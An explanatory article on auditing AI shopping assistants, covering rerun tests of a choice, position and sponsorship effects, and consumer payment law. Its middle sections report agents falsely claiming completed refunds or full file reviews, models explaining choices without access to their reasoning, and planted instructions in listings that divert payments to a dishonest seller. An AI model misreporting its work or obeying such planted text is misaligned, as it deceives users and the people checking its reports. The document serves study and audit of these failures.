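When the user asks "why" the next morning, the model has no stored memory of the computation behind its choice. The assistant's software sends it the conversation and the new question, and the model writes a reply that fits them. By then the software may have removed A's list of restaurants and the earlier reasoning to save space, and the provider may have switched to a different model.

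The remaining record may contain only the request, the order and the confirmation. A capable model can use those to write a convincing reason for choosing r-318, and so could a rival company's model that had nothing to do with the order. The explanation may be right, but it needn't draw on any knowledge of how the choice was made.

Models can also accept false information about their own past. Young's study included a hint that the model had chosen a particular answer to the same question in an earlier conversation, which never took place. The models switched to that answer in 650 of nearly 6,000 runs. They acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in only 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate for any hint given in words. If a user asks "You picked it because it was sponsored, didn't you?", an admission may therefore be no more reliable than a denial.

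The provider's instructions may also influence the reply. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. An assistant might readily comply if its provider told it to describe every choice as "based on your preferences", even when that was false.

### Agents that misreport what they did

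Describing an action should be easier than explaining a choice, because the results of the tool calls are often still in the model's input. Agents also misreport their actions, and researchers can measure how often these errors occur by comparing the agent's report with the log.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving models from eight families. In a typical case, an airline agent tells the customer that it has changed the booking and refunded $686, but the database shows neither the new booking nor the refund. Such false reports occurred in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. Most tasks succeeded, so false reports occurred in about 6% of all conversations.

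In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false reports fell to 3% of failures. That may show the value of a second party who can check, but Advani warns that there was only one such setting and that it differed in other ways too.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for checking what happened. Advani tested whether five models could identify the false reports by reading the conversations, and none did much better than guessing, even with the full task description. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. Support staff who need to know whether a refund went through should look in the merchant's database instead of relying on another model's reading of the chat.

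More recent models have a similar problem with long tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

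In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so readers can infer little from the rates about a single restaurant search. The rates are more relevant to a request such as "compare every hotel near the conference", where the user can't easily tell that the assistant opened only four of thirty pages.

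None of this requires an intention to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, treats them simply as a mismatch between the report and the recorded actions. An agent that fails and says so has reported faithfully by that standard. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing report more reliably than finished work, although they didn't test this.

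### Linking each claim to evidence

An agent's report may be wrong, so a reviewer needs a quick way to check each statement in it. LEDGER, the tracer that Kim and colleagues built for OpenAI's coding agent, arranges a session so that a reviewer can follow a claim back to the evidence.

Its lowest layer contains the messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary software copies from the session. A model then groups these into units of work, such as one command with its output, and groups those units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds labelled links. A "produces" link connects an action to the file it created, a "checked_by" link connects a result to the test that checked it, and a "supports" link connects evidence to the claim it justifies.

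Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks. In the first, an agent summarised hourly air-pollution readings. Its first script crashed because an optional software package was missing, and LEDGER linked the crash to the repair and the successful second run. A reviewer could trace the final claim about daily pollution patterns back through a plot and tables to the script that made them.

In the second task, the agent added a route-finding function to an existing program. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points and added a safeguard with its own test. The agent's closing message mentioned one successful test run. Unlike that message, LEDGER showed which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

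Two demonstrations can't show how often the links are correct, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors with LEDGER than without it. They acknowledge that the model-made layers can be incomplete or wrong, and therefore keep the copied records visible underneath. Neither task involved a purchase, but the method would suit one. Suppose the assistant gave a fuller explanation of the dinner:

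| Statement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I compared three restaurants" | A's reply | The model received three; nothing shows that it compared them |
| "r-318 had the earliest delivery time" | A's reply | True |
| "It was within your $80 limit" | A's reply, the final charge | True of the food, false of the total |
| "I chose it because it was the earliest" | None | Unknown |

LEDGER could link A's reply to the last statement, and the link would look much like the others. But the reply alone can't show which of its details affected the choice. To find out, someone has to change one detail and have the model choose again.

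## Testing a choice by running it again

In a rerun, a tester gives the model the same text it had at 17:41, after A's list arrived and before the assistant ordered, and has it choose again. The tester can then remove the "sponsored" label and see whether the model still orders from r-318. The result doesn't depend on the assistant's own explanation of its choice.

One rerun isn't enough, because the same input can produce different choices. Software that runs a model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from those the model rates as likely, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. The tester therefore works with rates:

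1. Restore the saved inputs, and intercept every tool call so that the test doesn't order 100 dinners.
2. Rerun the choice unchanged, perhaps 100 times. If the model orders from r-318 in only 3 of them, either the original order was a fluke or the tester hasn't restored the inputs properly.
3. Change one feature, such as the label, the position, the price or the rating, and leave the rest alone.
4. Rerun the changed version just as often and compare how frequently the model picks each restaurant.

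The tester should choose which feature to test before starting. Someone who tries 20 features that make no difference will, on average, find one that seems to matter at the usual 95% confidence level.

### What the provider must have saved

A decision record lists the options and rules, but a rerun needs everything that could have affected the model's output:

- the full text the model received, including the provider's prompt, the conversation and the descriptions of its tools
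- anything the software added from the assistant's memory, such as "usually orders Thai"
- each service's complete reply, with its time of arrival
- the page or screenshot, if the assistant used a browser
- the exact model version and its settings
- the version of any ordinary code that removed options

Even with all of this, four things can spoil the test.

| Problem | Effect on the test | Remedy |
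|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Identical reruns give different choices | Repeat many times |
| Retired model version | The results apply to a different model | Keep old versions available while users can still complain |
| Live prices and menus | The model faces a different choice | Replay the saved replies instead of contacting A |
| Changed memory | Later orders influence the choice | Restore the memory as it was that evening |

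Chance affects some models' choices much more than others'. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical comparisons on Jev, a model that returns a choice instead of text, and got the same winner in 98.6% of them. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the much older GPT-3.5 chose the first of two film summaries 11% of the time in one run of a test and 49% of the time in another run on the same day.

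A retired model is the hardest problem to fix. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of a shop page to favoring the top row. A provider that rents its model from another company may be unable to rerun an old choice at all once that company retires the model.

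### Position and the first offer

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop to find out what affects an assistant's choice. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This let them separate the effect of each feature.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the left columns, Claude towards the middle and Gemini towards the right. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list, which is roughly what A sends. Telling the models to ignore position didn't reduce the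 effect much.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation closer to the dinner order, AI agents order Mexican food for invented customers from restaurants that have their own AI agents (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). When three restaurants differed only in their place in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each restaurant about equally often. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third.

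The timing of the services' replies is part of the input to a rerun. If service A answered in one second and a better service took four, a tester who gives the model both replies at once removes the delay that may have led the assistant to order from A.

Stronger models are generally less influenced by the order in which they see products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, using software that rewrites a shop's pages before the assistant reads them. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it saw that product first. For GPT-5, the effect was 17 points with ordinary pairs of products, and there was no clear effect when the two products had the same rating. In the same test, 30 people showed an effect of 4 points, which could have been chance.

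*PriceBench* (Kireyev, September 2026), a larger comparison, found a similar pattern. It gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices based on 179 real New York hotels, and ran each choice in two orders. Five models, all small ones that anyone can download, chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though several still tended to favour one position.

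The order of the options still affects a model's choice, but now seems to matter mainly when the options are close. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answers to law-school admission questions, which have one right answer, made no significant difference to the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in *Tampered ML* (2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, often changed their choice with the order when asked to pick the better of two research designs. Choosing a dinner is more like comparing research designs than answering an admission question.

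### Labels, endorsements and sales talk

Advertisers may be surprised by what Allouah and colleagues found about the "Sponsored" label, which made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. Their statistical model gives each feature a weight, b, which changes a product's share of choices like this:

```
new share = 0.10 × e^b / (0.10 × e^b + 0.90)
```

With GPT-4.1, the label had a weight of −0.248, which reduces a product's share from 10% to 8.0%. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of +0.802, which raises the share from 10% to 19.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raises it from 10% to 42.6%.

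The label's effect applies only when a product's position stays the same, but sponsors usually also pay to appear near the top. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row helped a product far more than the label hurt it. With Gemini, it helped only slightly more.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) discusses how a mild hint in the provider's prompt can steer a model towards sponsored products, and finds that users can stop this in 12 models by briefly asking for a table. Experiments that use a neutral prompt therefore can't show how a commercial assistant treats sponsors.

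Endorsements and sales talk still influence newer models. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" raised GPT-5's likelihood of choosing an ordinary product by 13 points, and by 53 points when the two products had the same price and rating. Stating a preference reduced this influence. Expert recommendations had almost no effect when the user's profile said that the user didn't trust them. An instruction such as "under $80" is a weaker guide, because it sets a ceiling without asking for the cheapest meal below it.

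Counting choices can hide how strong an influence is. If the model orders from r-318 in all 100 reruns with the label and all 100 without it, the label may still offset some of the $18 by which r-318 costs more than r-204. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures this strength by raising the price of the product with the sales line until the model chooses it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the line "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a price increase of just 1.6% brought that down to half. With "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", it chose the product every time at equal prices, and bringing that down to half took an increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

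A study ran 113,472 trials on seven models and found large differences between them. An expert endorsement was worth 19.8% on GPT-4o and 1.6% on Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o is old, and even GPT-5.4, the newest GPT model in Kireyev's comparison, came before GPT-6 Astra. A provider therefore has to test the model it uses.

### The dinner choice, 400 times

In this invented test, the provider has kept everything it needs and reruns the dinner choice 100 times in each of four versions.

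| Version of A's list | Reruns that order from r-318 |
|---|---|
| As it was: first place, "sponsored" label | 71 |
| Label removed | 48 |
| Moved to third place, label kept | 45 |
| Label removed and moved to third place | 22 |

Unlike the models in the mock shop, this assistant chooses the sponsored restaurant more often because of the label. The difference is 23 percentage points, with some uncertainty because each version has only 100 reruns:

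```
difference      = 0.71 − 0.48 = 0.23
standard error  = √(0.71 × 0.29 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.067
95% interval    = 0.23 ± 1.96 × 0.067 ≈ 0.10 to 0.36
```

The label's true effect is therefore probably between 10 and 36 points. A user who reran each version ten times by hand might get 7 orders from one version and 5 from the other. The interval would then run from about −22 to 62 points, which is too wide to show whether the label had any effect.

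The 23 points are good evidence for a complaint that this assistant favours sponsors in choices like this one. They don't show whether the label cost this user $18. The model ordered from r-318 in 48 reruns without the label, so it may have placed the original order anyway.

### The probability of necessity

The user needs a different number, the probability that the assistant, having chosen r-318 with the label present, would have chosen another restaurant without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same evening can't be repeated without the label, but the two rates limit its possible values.

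Imagine that each run has its own fixed set of random draws, and that we could see what the model would do with those draws both with and without the label. Every run would then be one of four types. We know that 71 runs in 100 choose r-318 with the label and 48 choose it without, but not how far the two groups overlap. These are the two extremes:

| Type of run | Greatest overlap | Smallest overlap |
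|---|---|---|
| Chooses r-318 either way | 48 | 19 |
| Chooses r-318 only with the label | 23 | 52 |
| Chooses r-318 only without the label | 0 | 29 |
| Never chooses r-318 | 29 | 0 |

The overlap can't be more than 48, because only 48 runs choose r-318 without the label. It can't be less than 19, because 71 and 48 add up to 119 and there are only 100 runs.

The original order was one of the 71 runs that choose r-318 with the label. The label was necessary in at least 23 of those and at most 52:

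```
lowest  = (0.71 − 0.48) / 0.71 ≈ 0.32
highest = (1 − 0.48) / 0.71    ≈ 0.73
```

The chance that the label made the difference is between 32% and 73%. More reruns would make the two rates more precise but wouldn't close this gap, because reruns can't reveal the overlap. With only 100 reruns of each version, the rates are also uncertain, which widens the range to roughly 14% to 92%.

These bounds depend on an assumption that Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, which here means that how the model would respond with or without the label is independent of whether the label was there. This holds within the reruns because the tester adds and removes the label. Exogeneity would fail if someone compared past orders from sponsored and unsponsored restaurants, because sponsored restaurants also tend to be higher on the list. The original order must also have been a typical run of the labelled version,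 which is why the restored inputs have to be complete.

A tester could get a single answer by also assuming monotonicity, which means that the label never stops the model from choosing a restaurant it would otherwise have chosen. The overlap is then as large as possible, and the probability of necessity is exactly 32%. But in the mock shop the label made models less likely, on average, to choose a product, so a tester shouldn't take monotonicity for granted.

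Extra information can also narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed this for measured background factors, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so with partial knowledge of what causes what. Suppose the reruns start from the user's message, and the model sometimes takes "under $80" to include fees. If the decision record shows that the model counted only the food in the original run, the tester could calculate the bounds from the reruns in which it did the same.

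If the provider runs the model with no randomness, the same input always gives the same choice, so one rerun without the label shows whether the label changed the choice for that order. Hosted models can still give different choices for the same input, even at a temperature of zero.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted a cause as responsible if it more than doubles the rate of the outcome. When it does, the probability of necessity is above 50%. Here the label raises the rate from 48 to 71, a factor of about 1.5, so the test can't settle whether the label probably made the difference.

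The answer changes if the complaint is about the whole paid placement. Without the label and the first place, the model orders from r-318 in only 22 reruns. The placement more than triples that rate, so the probability of necessity is at least 69%. This assumes that r-318 would have been third on A's list if it hadn't paid, but only A knows whether that is true. If A wouldn't have listed it at all, the assistant couldn't have chosen it from A's list, and the payment was certainly necessary.

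### Influences that a rerun can expose

The same method works for several other influences, as long as they reached the model as part of its input.

| Possible influence | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Paid placement | Remove the label, restore the unpaid order, or both |
| The provider's own products | Swap the brand names, or remove instructions that favour them |
| Seller text written to sway the assistant | Replace it with a plain description of the same facts |
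| Planted instructions | Delete the suspicious passage |

When one company runs both the assistant and the shop, as Amazon does with Alexa+, it is worth testing whether the assistant favours the company's own products. Evidence is mixed on whether models favour their makers without being told to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments in which models favoured things associated with themselves, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference for a model's own writing over other models' writing. Models can also favour their makers' home country. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked more than 2,000 questions and found that Gemini and GPT clearly favoured American brands and culture, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced.

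Seller text is harder to judge, because a better description may help the assistant. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite had no clear effect in three quarters of cases, but in the rest it raised the product's share by 9 to 24 points. A rerun can measure the gain, but someone still has to decide whether the text was informative or manipulative.

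Planted instructions are passages in a listing or web page that are made to look like commands to the assistant. In the Microsoft simulation, they often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller when the buyer's agent used GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted them, and GPT-4.1 mostly did. If an assistant nearly always chooses a seller when such a passage is present and almost never does once it is deleted, there is little doubt that the passage caused the choice.

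Some influences happen before the saved input exists. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that steers the user by choosing which questions to ask. If it asks about speed and never about price, the user's answers will favour fast, expensive restaurants, and rerunning the choice with a label removed won't reveal this. The tester would have to rerun the conversation with different questions and guess the user's replies. A rerun also can't show why A returned these three restaurants, or what B would have offered.

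### Who could run the tests, and at what cost

The provider is in the best position to rerun a choice because it has the model, the prompt and the memory. But it is also the company under suspicion, and could choose the version of the test that makes it look best. It would be sensible for an outside auditor to set the test in advance, and for the provider to run it on inputs whose hashes it deposited with a third party when the assistant made the original choice.

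Researchers and consumer groups can test a model through its programming interface, but they usually don't have the provider's prompt or the assistant's memory of the user. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through both the programming interface and the app or website that consumers use. On average, the websites in the two sets of answers overlapped by only 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Outside tests are better for comparing models than for explaining one person's order.

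The computing for reruns costs little. The 80,000 trials by Cherep and colleagues used about 2.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or about 31,000 per trial. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 200 such trials would cost about $19, a dollar more than the user could have saved by ordering from r-204. Rerunning only the final choice would cost less, since those trials included the browsing, but staff time and storing old models would cost much more than the computing. Reruns therefore make more sense for a pattern of complaints or an expensive trip than for a single dinner.

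Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or evaluators publish how sensitive each model is to position, price and labels. Support staff could then look up the usual size of an effect without testing every order. These sensitivity profiles would need frequent updates. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which measured brand preferences in 102 models over 11 days that autumn, calls its panel a "dated specimen".

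### How far a test resembles the live service

Providers can object that an assistant may behave differently in a test than it does for customers. This is a strong objection to the published experiments. Buecheler and colleagues say that their forced choice between two products measures susceptibility under clean conditions and doesn't predict behaviour in a live shop. Kireyev didn't test models that use tools or work over several turns, but in real shopping an assistant may search again, open reviews or ask the user a question.

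It is weaker against a rerun from saved inputs, where the model receives the text of a real order with one label removed. But the rerun usually covers a single step. If removing the label would have led the assistant to look at another service, the tester has no saved reply from that service and must either stop there or invent one.

A provider could avoid some of these problems by experimenting on the live service. Its software could shuffle each list before passing it to the model and log the order used. Each option's position would then be random, so the provider could use its ordinary records to measure how position affects real purchases. Sellers would also gain less by paying for first place. However, the assistant would lose any useful information in the original order, such as which restaurants are most reliable.

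## How disputes are decided, and who must keep and disclose records

A rerun may show that the "sponsored" label influenced the dinner order, but someone still has to decide who pays for the $91 meal. The user can complain to service A, to the bank that issued the card or to the assistant provider. Each applies different rules and needs different records. Most of the rules are older than AI assistants, and lawyers disagree about how they apply.

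### Whether the user has to honour the order

In the United States, A would rely on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted, by the Future of Privacy Forum's count. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person's review. That definition covers both the assistant and A's checkout, so the assistant can probably commit its user to an order. A still has to show that the order came from this user's assistant. An access token or a signed request would help.

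A user's private instruction is harder to enforce against the seller. Under ordinary agency law, a seller can rely on the authority that a customer's representative appears to have, if the customer created that appearance. In Luitel's shirt example, the user had allowed the assistant to check out. So if agency law applies, the seller would probably keep the sale, and the user would have to pursue the provider. A mandate forbidding the purchase would change this if it reached the seller, because a seller can't rely on authority it knows the assistant lacks.

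It is unclear whether agency law applies to software. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, reports that bankers, technology companies and consumer advocates debated the question at a symposium in late 2025. If agency law does apply, the user would be entitled to loyalty, and the assistant's side would have to disclose a commission from A and get the user's consent to it. Otherwise, a provider may be free to favour A as long as it deceives nobody.

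### The right to undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a way out of some automated transactions. It applies if someone makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and that program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. After discovering the error, the individual must also:

- promptly tell the other party about it, and that they didn't intend to be bound
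- take reasonable steps to return what they received, or follow the other party's reasonable instructions
- not have used it or benefited from it

Companies can't remove this right through their terms.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section as letting users escape purchases that an assistant made without giving them a chance to correct a mistake, but the wording is narrower. It fits a diner who types "40" instead of "4" into A's own ordering bot well. In the dinner example, however, the assistant dealt with A's checkout. A could argue that the assistant was the user's program, so no individual made an error in dealing with the checkout. The user could reply that the error happened in the chat with the assistant, which is another company's program, but that company didn't sell the dinner.

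The conditions also exclude many real complaints, since a user cannot, for example, return a dinner after eating it. A traveller who discovers within the hour that the assistant has booked a hotel in Naples, Florida, instead of Naples, Italy, is in a much better position. The outcome depends on the record of the approval screen, which shows whether the user saw the city, the dates and the total and could still go back. Merchants therefore have their own reason to want assistants to ask users before buying.

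### Paying by debit card or credit card

Many users will go to their bank before they argue about contracts. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover US debit card payments. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, and one who reports it within 60 days loses at most $500. The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer. But if the consumer gave someone a card or login and that person made transfers the consumer hadn't agreed to, the consumer is generally liable for them until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

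Lawyers and bankers disagree about whether this exception covers an assistant. The law firm Goodwin considers the matter largely settled. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) states that users who share their card or login details with a person or an AI system must accept the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open, and its doubts deserve some weight because its members would save money if users were liable. Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, explains that the rule fits badly because Regulation E recognises only authorised and unauthorised transfers, while an assistant's purchase often combines a real permission with a result the user never wanted.

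If the man in Los Angeles who reported a $200 reservation charge had used a debit card, then on Goodwin's reading his bank would look for the date he gave Instinct the card and any notice withdrawing that permission. His requests in the chat would hardly matter.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and requires the card issuer to prove that a charge was authorised. A charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". This probably includes charges made by most assistants that a user has connected, even when the assistants exceed their instructions.

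A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They normally have 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge. The official commentary on Regulation Z lists late delivery as an example, so this rule could cover the meal that arrived at 19:25. The deciding record is A's quoted delivery time of 18:50. The user's deadline of 19:00 matters only if A accepted it as part of the order. For the complaint about the price, the issuer would want to see the final basket and the user's approval of $91.

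Goodwin warns merchants that some customers will misuse this route. A user who dislikes what the assistant chose has a reason to describe the purchase as a failed delivery. The merchant usually bears the loss, and its payment company may stop serving it if it has too many such disputes.

Some payment methods give users no right to dispute a purchase. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol that lets an assistant pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. The payment settles at once, and nobody has a right to reverse it. An assistant that looks for the lowest fee could therefore save its user a few cents but lose them the right to dispute the purchase. In a dispute, a record of how the assistant paid may matter more than a record of why it made the purchase.

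### What Visa requires

Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for assistants' payments to 18 April 2026. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's public rulebook now requires identity verification and a Visa-approved token for these purchases. According to Goodwin, the provider must also register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep the transaction records. In April, Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention agents.

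According to TinyFish, a clause in Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But the vendor Evidora (2026) reports Visa's confirmation that its zero-liability promise covers purchases by AI agents. Both can be true, because zero liability protects cardholders from unauthorised charges, and the clause makes it harder to call an assistant's purchase unauthorised. Cardholders would probably still be protected if someone stole their assistant account, but probably not if the assistant misread an instruction to spend under $80.

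Visa's rules govern its clients, which are financial institutions. They don't give the cardholder a contract with Visa, so the cardholder has to rely on the law and on the agreement with the bank.

Visa's dispute process also has little room for evidence of what the user authorized. According to TinyFish, a merchant can defend an online sale by showing that it verified the cardholder's identity, delivered to a matching address, and saw the same device and card in an earlier undisputed purchase. With Muse or Instinct, the device is the assistant's cloud computer, so a match shows that the same assistant made both purchases. TinyFish found neither a dispute code for an assistant's mistake nor a field for a mandate in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, so a bank employee who received proof that the user meant $80 to include fees could have nowhere to enter it.

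TinyFish also reports that Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days. That is long enough for a dinner reservation. But if the period starts when the order is placed, a hotel booking made in January for August would only be covered until May, before the stay begins.

The payment processor Worldpay reports that the card networks have so far not generally changed who bears the loss when an assistant makes a purchase. The card issuer usually bears the risk of fraud if the assistant has authenticated properly. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force on payments made by assistants.

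### American Express and the assistant's errors

American Express has gone further than Visa and promised to cover some mistakes by the assistant itself. It announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026 as a future benefit for US credit cards. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) set these conditions:

- the assistant is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit
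- American Express received the purchase intent that the cardholder approved
- the purchase departs from that intent
- the cardholder has started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. It may not cover requests that nobody can verify, and the terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples. A request for "no more than $80 including fees" should qualify, but "a nice dinner for my parents" wouldn't, although people hire human concierges to make that kind of judgement.

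Deciding a claim will depend on comparing the approved intent with the basket. The protection applies only if American Express receives the intent, but merchants can choose whether to share the basket, Luke Gebb of American Express told Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Without the basket, American Express would know that the user wanted a peanut-free meal and that A charged $91, but not what was in the bag.

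American Express's promise is a better approach than another argument about authorisation, because it allows for cases where a user authorises an assistant and still receives the wrong thing. But the company reserves the right to change the terms at any time, and the promise covers only the assistants it registers.

### The EU and the UK

EU payment law puts the user in a somewhat stronger position. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank believes the customer authorised the payment, it has to prove this, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. The UK has kept similar rules.

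Most online payments in Europe also need strong authentication, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone, so the bank's record of that step will usually decide whether the user authorised the payment. TinyFish reports that in July 2026 more than 30 European card issuers, including Barclays and ING, took part in live AI-agent purchases that used passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device. A passkey approval of the $91 would be strong evidence that the user agreed to the price, but it would not show anything about the peanuts.

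The directive also gives payers a refund right that could suit a standing permission. A payer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The bank can require the payer to prove this. A user who had allowed "dinner every Friday" could use earlier orders as evidence of a normal price.

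European consumers often don't need evidence to return goods, because they can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Luitel's user could send the shirt back without anyone having to reconstruct what the assistant did. The right doesn't cover fresh meals, flights or hotel rooms for particular dates, and most of the complaints about Instinct concerned travel and restaurants.

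In the UK, a credit card issuer shares the seller's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This helps if a hotel breaks its promise, but not if the assistant ordered the wrong room and the hotel supplied it, because the hotel has then done nothing wrong. The protection may also fail if the payment goes through another company between the card issuer and the seller.

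The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, published work on AI agents and consumers in March 2026, along with guidance for businesses. The guidance treats a company as responsible for its AI agent's conduct, much as it is for an employee's, so an assistant provider couldn't excuse a false statement about a cancellation fee by blaming the model. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, but it doesn't decide individual claims. Its work is therefore more likely to change how providers behave than to recover one user's $91.

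### The provider's terms and their limits

If the merchant delivered what the assistant ordered and the bank finds that the user authorised it, the user's remaining claim is against the assistant provider. Goodwin considers this the real area of risk, because no US payment statute settles it. Courts would have to look at "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". In Goodwin's example, an assistant books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never said the connection had to be long enough to make, because no one would think to say so.

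According to Morgan Lewis, consumer terms typically include a disclaimer about the accuracy of other companies' information, an instruction for the traveller to check the confirmation, and a cap on the provider's liability at the amount paid for the service. If the assistant is free, as Instinct is for consumers, the user would recover nothing from the provider under such a cap.

Several rules restrict these terms. A US court can refuse to enforce a term that it finds unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair to the weaker party. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this a risk for terms that put all responsibility on the user. A provider may also mislead users if it advertises hands-free booking but tells them in the small print to verify every detail. In the UK, a company can't exclude its duty to provide a consumer service with reasonable care and skill. EU law requires a digital service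 to meet the terms of the contract and the customer's reasonable expectations. While the service continues, the provider generally has to prove that it has met these requirements.

Morgan Lewis points out that the design of the service, the authority it gives the assistant and the promises made to the consumer may also count in a dispute, so calling the assistant "merely a tool" in the terms doesn't settle it.

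Morgan Lewis lists seven kinds of booking error and says the companies behind an assistant should allocate responsibility for them in their contracts. Each kind requires a different record.

| Error | Record that would usually decide it |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or outdated supplier information | The supplier's reply as the assistant received it |
| Failure in a booking or payment connection | Tool-call log and the service's order database |
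| Misinterpreted instruction | The user's own words, next to the values the assistant sent |
| Unauthorised, duplicate or incomplete reservation | The approval or mandate, and the order numbers |
| Cancellation fee or loyalty benefit not applied | The terms at booking and the loyalty number in the request |
| Wrong price, tax or fee | The basket at checkout and the final charge |
| Change or cancellation without approval | The approval message and the page before the click |

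A provider could hold the records for the third row by itself, but most of the other rows depend on a second company. A contract that allocates the loss will be hard to apply if it doesn't require that company to keep and share its records.

The contracts should also set out how a user proves an error, how quickly they must report it, and what they get back. A refund for the original hotel room would not cover a replacement at midnight that costs three times as much. Morgan Lewis therefore suggests deciding in advance whether reimbursement includes replacement lodging, ground transport and change fees.

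### Who must keep a record

US law requires banks to keep, for two years, evidence that they followed Regulations E and Z, but it has no comparable general rule for companies that run consumer assistants. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create one. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

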